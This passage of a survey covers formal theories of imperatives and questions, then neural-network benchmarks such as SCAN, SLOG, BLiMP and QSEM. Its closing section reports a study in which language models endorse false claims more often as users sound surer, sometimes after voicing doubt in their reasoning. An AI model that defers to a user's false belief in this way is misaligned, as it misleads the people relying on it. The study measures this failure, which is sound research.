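Starr objects that the choice depends entirely on this conflict. If a parent says "Take out the trash or wash the dishes, or do both!", the child can do both, so the options don't conflict and the account wrongly requires both chores. The linguist Kai von Fintel suggested reading a silent "only" into the first two options, so that they exclude each other again. But if plain "Take out the trash or wash the dishes" also has the silent "only", a child who does both chores has disobeyed, which seems wrong.

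### Commands as statements about what you should do

In Magdalena Kaufmann's account (2012), "Close the window" has the same content as "You should close the window". The context supplies a set of situations to consider and a ranking of them, and that content is true if you close the window in every top-ranked situation.

A command differs from an ordinary "should" statement in its conditions on use. The speaker must have the authority to settle the matter, and it must be open whether you will close the window. When these conditions hold, listeners adjust the ranking so that the sentence comes out true. Kaufmann uses these conditions to answer the "That's a lie" objection to Lewis's paraphrase. A speaker who meets them cannot be mistaken, so listeners never have occasion to call the command false.

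Ross's inference is valid on this definition. If you post the letter in all the top-ranked situations, then in all of them you post it or burn it. Kaufmann treats commands as statements, so a defender of his account can use Hare's reply. Free choice doesn't follow from the definition either, because "You should take out the trash or wash the dishes" is true even if you take out the trash in every top-ranked situation. The permission to do either one has to come from a further principle.

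Starr raises a related objection about two whole commands joined by "or". "You should take out the trash or you should wash the dishes" is true if either half is true. The smallest change to the ranking that makes it true would therefore require one particular chore, leaving the child no choice. In the account's favour, "Take the number 10 bus" answers "Which bus should I take?" just as well as "You should take the number 10 bus" does. Starr replies that people can settle a question without answering it. For example, if someone asks how to open a drink, you can settle the question by twisting off the lid.

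Starr admits that the modal account is close to his own, since in both, a command's main effect is to change a ranking. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, combines the modal and property accounts by taking a command to denote a property of the addressee that contains a modal.

### Preferences

Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer treat a command as a statement about the speaker's preferences, roughly "I want you to close the window", which cannot be false if the speaker uses it properly. *Performing A Wish* (Condoravdi and Lauer, 2009) starts from the observation that people perform many different acts by saying what they want. Imperatives have a matching range of uses, including orders ("Sit down!"), suggestions ("Try the falafel!") and wishes ("Have a nice day!"). Starr accepts this range but thinks it should not be built into the meaning of imperatives, since statements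 and questions have varied uses too.

Whether the account validates the inference in Ross's paradox, from "Post the letter" to "Post the letter or burn it", depends on the logic of preference. The inference is valid if anyone who wants the letter posted must also want it posted or burned. It fails if a preference is a particular goal whose logical consequences need not also be goals. Free choice again needs something extra, because someone who wants one of two chores done may still prefer a particular one.

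Von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou's example "Go left! Go right! I don't care" is a problem for this account because the speaker wants neither in particular. Starr suggests that listeners supply an unspoken "or" between the two commands, so the speaker need only want the listener to go one way or the other. The same thing happens with statements, as when a detective whose suspect has escaped tells two officers "He went left. He went right. I don't care, split up and find him!"

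Starr's own theory also uses preferences, but in it a command changes the preferences that speaker and listener jointly assume, rather than describing preferences. He represents these as ordered pairs of sets of situations, where ⟨p, q⟩ means that p is preferred to q. "Close the window" adds the pair ⟨closed, open⟩, and a statement removes situations from every set. This explains why some commands are odd. If a sergeant says "Clean that latrine!" and then "Don't clean that latrine!", each option is preferred to the other, so no choice is best. After "Unicorns have never existed, and never will", the command "Bring me a unicorn!" ranks the empty set of situations above everything else.

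The word "or" makes two copies of the context and applies one half of the sentence to each. A child told "Take out the trash or wash the dishes" is undecided between two sets of preferences and may act on either. When the child learns that the trash is already out, the first copy drops out because taking out the trash is no longer possible, leaving only the dishes. For Starr, a conclusion follows if accepting it after the premises changes nothing. Accepting "Post the letter or burn the letter" after "Post the letter" creates a second copy, so the "or" command does not follow.

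This definition is too strict. "Eat apples and bananas!" no longer entails "Eat apples!", because accepting the second command adds a new pair. Starr offers a looser definition, on which a conclusion follows if it leaves the addressee's good choices unchanged, and anything entailed by a good choice also counts as good. This restores the inference about apples, but it also brings back Ross's inference when "or" is inside a single command, as in "Make it the case that you post or burn the letter". To block that inference, Starr proposes that such a command also split the context into one copy for each option, but he only sketches this and doesn't work it into the formal system.

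### Obeyed, disobeyed and not in force

Vranas defines commands by their compliance conditions, representing each as an ordered pair ⟨S, V⟩, where S is the set of situations that satisfy the command and V is the set that violate it. The two sets cannot overlap, but they need not cover every situation. For "Close the window", they cover every situation, because S contains those in which you close it and V contains the rest. For "If it rains, close the window", S contains only the situations with rain and a closed window, and V only those with rain and an open one. Situations without rain are in neither set, and Vranas says the command is avoided in them.

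In plainer terms, the command is obeyed in S, disobeyed in V and not in force elsewhere. (In his 2011 paper, Vranas also calls a command "obeyed" when it is avoided, that is, not in force.) You can satisfy a command without intending to comply. If I shout "Get out!" when you are already leaving, you satisfy a command that you get out, but not a command that you get out because I said so.

The table compares the plain command and the conditional one with two other commands that are easily confused with the conditional.

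| Situation | Close the window. | If it rains, close the window. | Let it be the case that if it rains, you close the window. | If you don't close the window, let it not rain. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, window closed | obeyed | obeyed | obeyed | not in force |
| Rain, window open | disobeyed | disobeyed | disobeyed | disobeyed |
| Dry, window closed | obeyed | not in force | obeyed | not in force |
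| Dry, window open | disobeyed | not in force | obeyed | obeyed |

The three commands with "if" are disobeyed in the same situation. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued on these grounds that it doesn't matter whether a command is obeyed or is not in force, since the addressee deserves no punishment and earns no reward in either case. Vranas replies that without this distinction, "If it rains, close the window" would have the same structure as the last command in the table, which asks for something about the weather. He also compares conditional commands to bets. If I bet that you will marry him, on condition that he proposes, and he never proposes, I neither win nor lose.

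The conditional commands in "If it rains, close the window, and if it stays dry, close the window" should together amount to "Close the window". But if obeying the whole required obeying both parts, you could never obey it, because the two parts are never in force together. Under Vranas's rule, you disobey the whole if you disobey either part, the whole is not in force if neither part is, and otherwise you obey it.

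Satisfaction alone does not solve Ross's paradox, so Vranas defines validity by reasons. In his 2011 paper, a command follows from others if every reason that supports the premises must also support the conclusion. Suppose the reason for posting a letter is that somebody is waiting for it. This reason favours posting the letter over burning it, but not burning it over leaving it on a desk, so on a strict view of support it does not favour "Post the letter or burn it". Vranas distinguishes strong and weak support and argues that wavering between them explains many disagreements about which arguments are valid. As for free choice, either option satisfies a command with "or", but this does not mean that both are permitted, since another command may forbid one of them.

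Vranas mentions another disputed argument, from "If it rains, close the window" to the command to close the window if it both rains and thunders. You can't disobey the second command without disobeying the first. But on a rainy day without thunder, you can satisfy the first while the second is not in force. The argument is therefore valid if validity means preserving non-violation, but invalid if it means preserving satisfaction.

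"If it rains, close the window" and "It is raining" seem to yield "Close the window", in an argument that mixes commands with a statement. *New foundations for imperative logic iii* (Vranas, 2016) covers such cases with one definition, on which an argument is valid if every fact that sustains the premises must sustain the conclusion. A fact sustains a command if it favours satisfying the command over violating it, and it sustains a statement if its existence guarantees that the statement is true. The ordinary definition of validity for statements is a special case of this one, which is how Vranas answers Jørgensen's dilemma.

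On Starr's account, the same conditional command adds a preference for situations with rain and a closed window over those with rain and an open one. These are the same two sets that Vranas uses. A preference guides action only when its two sets cover every situation still possible, so the command does not affect what to do until the addressee learns that it is raining. On a modal account, "if" can limit "should" to the rainy situations.

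To-do list theories have more trouble with conditional commands. Listing "close the window" would be too strong, while listing "close the window if it rains" would count anyone as complying on a dry day. Nate Charlow proposes keeping a separate list for each set of circumstances. Starr objects that this still cannot handle "If Chris tries to leave, I'll distract him and you close the door!", in which one condition governs both a statement and a command.

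### The scope of "not", "and" and "or"

"Don't open the box and the bag" has two readings. If "not" applies to the combination, the command forbids opening both but not opening just one. If "not" applies to each part, the command forbids opening either.

| What the addressee opens | "Not both" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | disobeyed | disobeyed |
| Only the box | obeyed | disobeyed |
| Only the bag | obeyed | disobeyed |
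| Neither | obeyed | obeyed |

Only the middle two rows can show which reading someone has in mind. Starr assumes the "not both" reading when he says that "Don't eat apples!" intuitively entails "Don't eat apples and bananas!", since the inference would fail on the "neither" reading. "Don't open the box or the bag" normally means "neither", while "Don't open the box or don't open the bag" lets the addressee choose which to leave shut.

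"Don't close the window" forbids closing it, whereas cancelling the order to close it would leave you free to close it or not. Starr's formal language therefore lets "not" apply to the action commanded but not to the command as a whole. Vranas defines the negation of a command by exchanging S and V. The negation of "If it rains, close the window" is then "If it rains, don't close the window", and neither command is in force on a dry day.

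"And" and "or" can also join commands to statements. If two friends can afford only five of the six books they have picked, one might say, "Put back *Waverly* or I'll put back *Naked Lunch*. I don't care which." The sentence neither orders the listener to put back a book nor asserts that the speaker will. Vranas sees little use for a rule that joins commands to statements, but Starr regards such sentences as the best evidence for his own approach. If "and" and "or" can combine several commands and statements in one sentence, the sentence's effect on a conversation can be worked out only from the effects of its parts. Portner's rules apply to whole main clauses, so they would need to follow the sentence's internal structure, and a command's effect would then be part of its meaning after all.

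An imperative joined to another clause by "and" can form a warning rather than an order. After "Make flour tortillas and Mom will complain", the speaker can add "So don't make flour tortillas". That continuation would make no sense after "I'll make the chile and you make the tortillas!", which does tell the listener to make tortillas.

### Commands inside other sentences

In "Ann told Ben to close the window", the clause "to close the window" is an infinitive, not an imperative. The order binds Ben because the object of "told" is the understood subject of "close". But "Ann promised Ben to close the window" commits Ann. In the nested report "Ann told Ben to tell Cem to close the window", Ben is bound to pass on an order, which does not bind Cem until Ben does so.

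Linguists have claimed that Slovenian and Korean allow true imperatives after a verb of saying, where English normally uses an infinitive or a quotation. If so, an imperative clause in these languages doesn't always mean that someone is giving an order now. An imperative's subject is normally the addressee, which Zanuttini, Pak and Portner (2012) explain by grammatical agreement inside the clause. A reported command involves two conversations, so it has two possible addressees. The Slovenian imperative is usually described as being in the second person and applying to the person now listening, while the Korean one is described as applying to the person the original speaker was talking to. Native speakers should check these descriptions before they are used in a test.

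| Sentence | Whose order? | Who is bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the window. | The speaker's | The listener |
| Ann told Ben to close the window. | Ann's | Ben |
| Ann told Ben, "Close the window." | Ann's | Ben |
| Ann said to close the window. | Ann's | Unspecified; perhaps the listener |
| Slovenian type: "Ann said that close the window" | Ann's | The listener |
| Korean type: "Ann said to Ben that close the window" | Ann's | Ben |

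Some accounts explain reported commands more easily than others. Portner's rule adds a property to a to-do list only when a main clause denotes it, so the clause after "told" can denote the property of closing the window without adding anything to the reader's list. Vranas treats commands as abstract objects that exist whether or not anybody issues them, so "told" can relate Ann and Ben to such an object. For Starr, the meaning of an imperative is the change it makes to a conversation. To cover the Slovenian and Korean cases, his theory would need a rule that applies this change to Ann's conversation rather than the conversation where the report is made. On Kaufmann's account, the conditions on authority would also have to apply to Ann rather than the person reporting her words.

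On every account, a report of an order has truth conditions, while the order itself has compliance conditions. Suppose Ann told Ben to close the window if it rained, the day stayed dry, and Ben left the window open. The report that Ann gave him this order is true, although Ben neither obeyed nor disobeyed the order.

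## Networks trained on small languages of questions and commands

A language model trained on much of the web may have read "Who did Noah give the cake to?", or something close to it, so it could analyze the sentence correctly from memory. To avoid this problem, researchers invent a small language and train a network on it alone, starting from random settings. They know every sentence in the training data and can hold back chosen combinations for the test. The network cannot answer these from memory, though it could still get them right by using a shortcut.

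Most of this work trains a network to read a sentence and write out its meaning in a notation the researchers chose, usually a list of actions for a command and a logical formula for a question.

### Commands as lists of actions

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, the best-known artificial language of commands, in 2018. Four of its verbs can stand alone ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"), while "turn" needs a direction. All five can take "left" or "right", with or without "opposite" or "around" before it, which gives 4 + 5 × 2 × 3 = 34 phrases. Each phrase can be used as it is or followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102, and "and" or "after" can join any two of those. The total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions.

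Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, write out the rules in full. They apply to "look right after jump opposite left twice" as follows:

1. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, so "jump opposite left" becomes LEFT LEFT JUMP.
2. "Twice" repeats this, giving LEFT LEFT JUMP LEFT LEFT JUMP.
3. "Look right" becomes RIGHT LOOK.
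4. "After" puts the second half of the command first. The result is LEFT LEFT JUMP LEFT LEFT JUMP RIGHT LOOK.

In SCAN, the action sequence paired with each command specifies what would count as obeying it. But SCAN has no "or", "not" or "if", so the problems of free choice and of commands that are not in force do not arise. The same pairs could also serve as descriptions of what a robot did, so the task does not depend on the sentences being imperatives. SCAN therefore tests whether a network can compose the content of a command, but not whether it can handle force or embedding.

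In the "jump" split, the training data contain every command without "jump", plus "jump" on its own with its action. The test set contains the other 7,706 commands with "jump". Anyone who understands "walk twice" and knows what "jump" means should understand "jump twice". Lake and Baroni's networks got nearly all of the test commands wrong, although they did almost perfectly on a random selection of unseen commands.

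The failure on "jump" is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues showed that Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, come close to a perfect score when the training data includes more verbs. Moisio and colleagues added up to 90 nonsense verbs, such as "qwert", while keeping the amount of training data roughly constant, and accuracy on "jump" rose from near zero to 93%. The network sees "jump" only on its own in training, and dozens of other verbs that all behave alike give it much more reason than a few would to treat "jump" as the same kind of word.

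Moisio and colleagues also tested whole structures. They held back all but one example of "opposite" from training and added invented patterns that combine a verb and a direction in other ways. Accuracy rose with the number of patterns, about as much as it had for verbs. They conclude that new structures are not inherently harder for Transformers than new words. But the wrong kind of variety can lower accuracy. In the setting where accuracy on "jump" had reached 93%, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns cut it to 76%, probably because the network then saw fewer examples of each.

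Joost Bastings and colleagues objected in 2018 that the parts of a SCAN action sequence depend very little on one another, so a simple model can do well without composing in any interesting way. Logical formulas are more demanding in this respect, because the same person or thing may fill roles in several places.

### Questions as formulas

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) pairs sentences from a small fragment of English with formulas. A noun such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. The networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16–35% on the new combinations. COGS has no questions. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended it with "who" and "what" questions and relative clauses. By then, all the models tested scored at least 78% on COGS, but 18 of the 21 COGS tests only put a familiar word in a new position.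 SLOG has 17 tests of new structures, with 1,000 sentences each.

For "What did the baby eat?", the target formula is:

eat.theme(x4, ?) ∧ eat.agent(x4, x3) ∧ baby(x3)

Here x4 is an event of eating and x3 is the baby. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero, and "∧" means "and". The agent is the one who eats and the theme is what gets eaten. The question mark shows which role the question is about. "What" comes first in the sentence, so the network has to connect it to the missing object of "eat".

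Replacing the question mark in the formula with each candidate in turn would produce Hamblin's set of possible answers. But the formula doesn't show whether a good answer must list everything the baby ate. It would suit every exhaustive reading, so a perfect score is no evidence of which one, if any, a network has learned.

Six of the SLOG tests use questions with "who" or "what". The training data already include questions like "Who ate a cake?" and "What did Emma see?", which are about the subject or direct object of a simple transitive verb. The six tests change the verb, the role that the question is about or the surrounding phrases.

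The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Of the systems listed, Li and colleagues trained only the Transformer from scratch. T5 is a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. In the other three systems, a pretrained network feeds a component that combines the words. The AM-Parser, also from the 2023 tests, uses hand-written rules. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) used a small network to learn the rules instead. Later that year, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) returned to hand-written rules, but ones that distinguish what is to the left of a verb from what is to its right.

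| Kind of question | Transformer from scratch | T5 | AM-Parser | Learned rules | Left–right rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active subject: "Who wanted to sleep?" | 97 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Passive subject: "Who was helped by Emma?" | 32 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Direct object of a verb like "give": "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 16 | 99 | 29 | 0 | 100 |
| Indirect object: "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 42 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 100 |
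| With modified phrases: "What did the cat on a table see?" | 18 | 37 | 56 | 41 | 85 |
| Across a clause: "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

The left–right rules did best, averaging 91% across all 17 SLOG tests. They can derive the right formulas once each word has the right label. But the network supplies only the labels, so this result is not evidence that a network can learn the rules of composition.

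On questions about an indirect object, T5 wrongly put the question mark in the theme role 95% of the time, as in the object questions it had trained on. Its typical formula for "What did Liam say that the bear painted?" had no question mark and represented the statement that Liam said the bear painted.

Wei sorted the questions with modified phrases into ten patterns. The system with learned rules got every question right in six patterns and every question wrong in the other four, a split that an average score would not show. It succeeded when the question was about a subject ("Who cleaned a cake beside a car?") and failed when it was about the object of an active verb.

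Wei attributes the failures to a lack of questions with "who" or "what" in the training data, which would mean the system never saw a verb lose its object in this way. The later paper makes the same claim about the data, but the claim is mistaken. Li and colleagues give examples of such questions in the training set and say in an appendix that they added as many of them as there were corresponding statements. Moisio and colleagues also describe the training set as including them. In "What did Emma see?", for example, the verb has lost its object in just the way Wei says the system never saw. The division into patterns is still a real finding about the system, but a complete lack of examples cannot explain it.

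Scores also depend on how researchers write and mark the formulas. When Li and colleagues stopped penalising differences in the order of terms and the names of variables, T5's score on questions about the direct object of verbs like "give" rose from 47% to 99%. They also tried a notation without variables, in which "A cat slept" becomes "sleep(agent=cat)". T5 then scored 93% on indirect objects, up from almost zero, but only 48% on direct objects. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly because this notation is ambiguous. Even so, if T5 had simply mastered one kind of question and not the other, changing the notation should not have reversed which kind it did better on.

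### How variety in the training data affects questions

Moisio and colleagues suspected that SLOG is hard for Transformers partly because its training data are so uniform. They measured variety by counting the different structures that a given type of phrase has in the data. For example, "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" are noun phrases with different structures, but "a dog on a bed" doesn't add to the count because it has the same structure as "a cat on a mat".

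They first tested the idea on statements from COGS, where phrases like "the cake on the table" appear only as objects in training and the network must interpret them as subjects in the test. A Transformer scored about 2%. Adding participial phrases ("a dog eating a bone"), adjectives, relative clauses and plurals to the training data raised the score step by step to 69%. Further additions, including two invented kinds of noun phrase, raised it to 92%. Adding 60% more sentences of the existing kinds made no difference.

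Accuracy also depended on where the new phrases appeared. It was 6% when participial phrases appeared only in subjects and 17% when they appeared in objects as well, even though the test was about subjects. A plausible explanation is that the network has to see different phrases in the same positions before it treats them as interchangeable.

Together, the changes raised average accuracy on SLOG from 28% to 48%. This average excludes questions about active subjects, which Moisio and colleagues considered too easy. Most of the gain came from more varied noun phrases, which also improved accuracy on questions with modified phrases.

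Networks handled questions that reach across a clause better when the training data included seven more verb tenses, and improved most when it also included more varied noun phrases. In "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?", the formula has to record a tense for each verb. Without the extra tenses, 23% of the wrong formulas were wrong only because they attached something to the wrong event or thing, often a tense to the wrong verb. With the extra tenses, 3% were.

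For questions about indirect objects, the order of terms in the formula had the largest effect. The formula for "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" should have the jacket as theme and the question mark as recipient. When the terms followed the order of the sentence, the network had to fill the theme role before it had written the term for the jacket. In every training question, a role in that position was the one the question was about. The network had apparently learned to put a question mark there, and it wrote more than one question mark in 63% of its formulas. When the term for the jacket came earlier in the formula, that share fell to 18%.

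More varied training data therefore helps with some kinds of question. The added variety was in noun phrases and tenses, though, so the experiments do not show whether training on more kinds of question helps a network with a new kind. Accuracy also differed widely between training runs. Ordinary text is far more varied than SLOG, so a large language model might do much better than these small networks. Success on such a narrow language would also be weak evidence of how well a model handles ordinary English.

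### Learning verbs that take questions

SLOG has sentences with "say that" but none with "wonder who" or "know whether". Its notation would have to change to represent them. "What did Emma say that the cat found?" is a question, and "Emma said what the cat found" is a statement, but in SLOG's notation both would have a question mark as the theme of "find", inside what Emma said. To tell them apart, the notation would have to mark which clause each question mark belongs to.

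Experiments on verbs that embed questions come from a different line of research, which tries to explain why languages have the word meanings they do. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, present ease of learning as one possible explanation. Steinert-Threlkeld applied this idea to veridical uniformity in *An Explanation of the Veridical Uniformity Universal* (2019). He compared how fast networks learned the meanings of real verbs, which fit the generalisation, and of invented verbs, which break it. An invented verb might work like "know" before a "that" clause and like "be certain" before a question.

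The networks more easily learned the verbs that fit the generalisation. However, they learned from encoded descriptions of situations, so the experiment tested how hard meanings are to learn, not how well networks interpret sentences. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik caution that explanations of this kind depend on idealised models and need checking under weaker assumptions. If language models share this tendency, they would probably make mistakes with exceptions such as "learn".

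In *Learnability and constraints on the semantics of clause-embedding predicates*, Maldonado, Culbertson and Uegaki taught 40 English-speaking adults the invented verb "lem", which means "falsely believe". The participants saw situations that fit sentences like "Jo lems that it's raining outside", then judged further situations and received feedback. In the test, they judged "Jo lems what the weather is like" without feedback, in situations where Jo had a true belief about the weather, a false one or none.

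Participants accepted the sentence when Jo's belief was false and rejected it otherwise, significantly more often than chance. This result fits Roelofsen and Uegaki's rule that if a verb relates someone to an answer, it also relates them to the question. The result is not evidence for veridical uniformity, because "lem" would be non-veridical with both kinds of clause whatever the participants chose.

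The score also combined acceptances with rejections, but the rule only requires people to accept the sentence when Jo's belief is false. Participants may also have assumed that "lem" still meant being wrong about something, which would produce the same answers without any special expectation about verbs that take questions. A verb like "shknow", whose meaning changes with the clause, would be a harder case, because learners would have to give up the assumption that the verb keeps its meaning to get it right.

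## Tests of questions in pretrained language models

Unlike a network trained on an invented language, a pretrained language model may have seen the test sentences during training. In a behavioural test, researchers must infer what the model has understood from its replies or from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Most published tests that involve questions use one of four tasks: judging whether a sentence is good English, judging whether a statement answers a question, noticing that a question assumes something false, or saying what somebody believes.

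### Acceptable and unacceptable sentences

The oldest tests check grammatical form. "Ann found out who left" is acceptable and "Ann believes whether Ben left" is not, so a model that has learned which verbs take questions should treat the two differently.

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains over 10,000 example sentences from linguistics publications, each marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, labelled 1,043 of these sentences by the constructions they contain, and 99 have an embedded question. They trained classifiers to predict the marks using three models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the best model, BERT, released in 2018, averaged 0.58 on CoLA's test set, and human annotators averaged 0.70. The models did worse on sentences with embedded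 questions than on those with other embedded clauses.

This result was hard to interpret even when the models were new. Many of the 99 sentences come from one article about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who", which leave out most of the embedded question. The models may have had trouble with the missing words rather than with the embedding. The label also covers every sentence with an embedded question, whether or not the question makes the sentence good or bad.

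*BLiMP* (2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. Seven of the sets listed in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) deal with words like "who" and "what", and four of these contrast such a word with "that". For example, "Ann found out that Ben saw Cem" is acceptable and "Ann found out who Ben saw Cem" is not. Without "Cem", the judgements reverse.

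To pass, a model has to connect "who" to a missing noun phrase, as the networks trained on SLOG had to. But "found out" takes both kinds of clause, so the pair does not test whether the model distinguishes classes of verbs. A model could also pass by following the rule that "who" needs a gap somewhere after it, without representing what Ann found out. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings.

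Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5, using 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian. He calls one part of the test "embedded yes/no questions", but the examples are main-clause questions whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" GPT-4 judged all the English items of this kind correctly. For Norwegian, the paper reports both 78% and 100%, perhaps because the lower figure counts only exact matches with the expected rating.

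The unacceptable version of the example is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" Linguists usually discuss a different error, in which "is" moves from the relative clause to the front, giving "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" Johnsen's version adds "had" to the original sentence. A model could reject it because "had" and "will" do not fit together, so the high score is weak evidence that GPT-4 identified where the subject ends.

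### How often verbs take questions in ordinary text

If models learn which verbs take questions, they learn it mostly from text, so how often each verb appears with a question matters. *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (Carslaw, Milton and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that finds embedded clauses in parsed sentences. The program found almost 29 million of them in a sample of Dolma, an open corpus for training language models.

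| Embedded clause | Example | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Ann knows that Ben left | 19,195,112 | 66.3% |
| Question with "who", "what" etc. | Ann knows who left | 9,402,868 | 32.5% |
| Yes-no question | Ann knows whether Ben left | 261,274 | 0.9% |
| Alternative question | Ann knows whether Ben or Cem left | 108,819 | 0.4% |

The figure for yes-no questions is probably too low, because the program recognises one only if it begins with "whether". By the rules that Carslaw and colleagues describe, it would count the clause in "Ann asked if Ben left" as declarative. On hand-annotated sentences, about 90% of the clauses it picked out were really embedded clauses, and it found 91% of those present. Even so, declarative clauses far outnumber clauses with "whether". A model therefore has much less text from which to learn about "know whether" than about "know that",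 although a quarter of a million examples in a sample is still a lot.

The counts broadly agree with the verb classes that semanticists describe. Of 497,684 clauses under "believe", the program classified 19,787 as questions. Carslaw and colleagues inspected some of these and found that most were errors, but a few looked genuine, such as a report that someone "was also asked if she believed whether or not" an investigation was warranted. Two of the three native speakers among the researchers accepted such sentences. Eleven adjectives of emotion, including "happy" and "surprised", appeared with 175,479 declaratives and 47,877 questions with words like "who", but with only 293 clauses containing "whether", and many of those were also errors.

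Carslaw and colleagues did not test a language model. A researcher could test one by comparing its judgements with MegaAcceptability, a set of human ratings that Aaron White and Kyle Rawlins collected for about 50,000 sentences. The sentences combine 1,007 verbs with 50 sentence frames. If the model's judgements matched the ratings, that would not show why it rejects "believes whether". It might have learned something about the meaning of "believe", or only that the two words rarely occur together.

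### Which statements answer a question

One way to test meaning is to check whether a statement answers a question. *Computational Semantics and Evaluation Benchmark for Interrogative Sentences via Combinatory Categorial Grammar* (Funakura and Mineshima, 2023) presents QSEM, a set of 138 such items, each with one or more premises, a question and a label.

| Premise | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
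| Every Italian man wants to be a great tenor. | Who wants to be a great tenor? | yes |
| No delegate finished the report on time. | Which delegate finished the report on time? | no |
| Amish separated from the Mennonites in 1693. | When did the Anabaptists split? | unknown |

In the items that Funakura and Mineshima wrote themselves, "yes" means that the premises answer the question directly, and "no" means that they contradict something the question presupposes. For example, "Which delegate finished the report on time?" presupposes that some delegate did. QSEM has 23 yes-no questions, 15 with "who", 20 with "what", 22 with "which", 35 with "when" and 23 with "where". Most of the items with question words are based on SQuAD, a large set of questions about short passages. Others come from the linguistics literature and cover harder cases, such as "Who does everyone like?", which can be answered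 with one person whom everyone likes or with a list that pairs each person with someone they like.

Funakura and Mineshima ran QSEM on a program that parses the sentences, composes a formula for each and passes the formulas to a theorem prover. They count a statement as an answer to a question if its formula entails or contradicts the question's formula. The program translates "Did John meet Mary?" as "John met Mary or John did not meet Mary". In ordinary logic this is always true, so every statement entails it, and even "Bill ate lunch" would count as an answer. The program instead uses intuitionistic logic, in which proving an "or" normally means proving one of its halves, so a statement has to settle whether John met Mary to count as an answer.

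The formula for "Who smokes?" means that somebody smokes. "John smokes" entails it and so counts as an answer, no matter who else smokes. But "Somebody smokes" entails it too, although it would not satisfy anyone who asked the question. Funakura and Mineshima point out that other formulas would give the mention-some, weakly exhaustive and strongly exhaustive readings. They chose the simple one because they wanted to get composition working with existing parsers.

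The program produced a completely correct analysis for 68 of the 138 items, or 49%, after the researchers corrected some word labels by hand. Many of the other items failed because of parsing errors or wrong word labels. None of the three parsers could analyse "Which student met which professor?", and two of them parsed "which professor" as an embedded question. The 49% therefore measures this program and its parsers, and the paper has no results for a pretrained language model.

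Anyone who gives the items to a language model should check the labels first. In one item, Bill and Alice are students, Smith and Jones are professors, Bill likes Smith, and Alice likes Jones. The question is "Which student likes every professor?", and the label is "no". But the premises do not rule out that Bill also likes Jones, so "unknown" would be a reasonable reply. QSEM also leaves out embedded questions, so a perfect score would not show that a model can interpret "Dora knows who smokes".

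### False assumptions in users' queries

QSEM's "no" label depends on what the question presupposes. In 2020, Paloma Jeretic and colleagues built IMPPRES, an early test of presupposition in which language models judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) studies the proviso problem, which concerns presuppositions in complex sentences. People conclude from "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" that Theo has a wife, but some theories predict only that he has one if he hates sonnets.

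Other studies examine how models respond when a user's query contains something false. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five queries that express increasing confidence in it. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. In the first, neutral query, the user asks the model to verify this. In the second query, the user says that it has come to their attention, and in the third, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the fourth, the user requests an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth, the user demands a report.

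Another language model then judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. Its judgements closely matched those of human annotators on 397 replies, with an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). The table gives the percentage of replies that disagreed with a false claim, for models set to write out their reasoning before replying.

| Model | Neutral | Tentative belief | Evidence taken for granted | Writing request | Writing demand |
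|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 61.3 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 58.8 |

Since the claim stays the same across each row, the decline comes from the wording, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. The models also agreed with true claims more often when the user sounded surer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 80% of true claims in neutral queries and 91% in writing demands. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 outputs in which two of the models supported false claims, and in 57% of them the written reasoning contained some doubt before the reply endorsed the claim.

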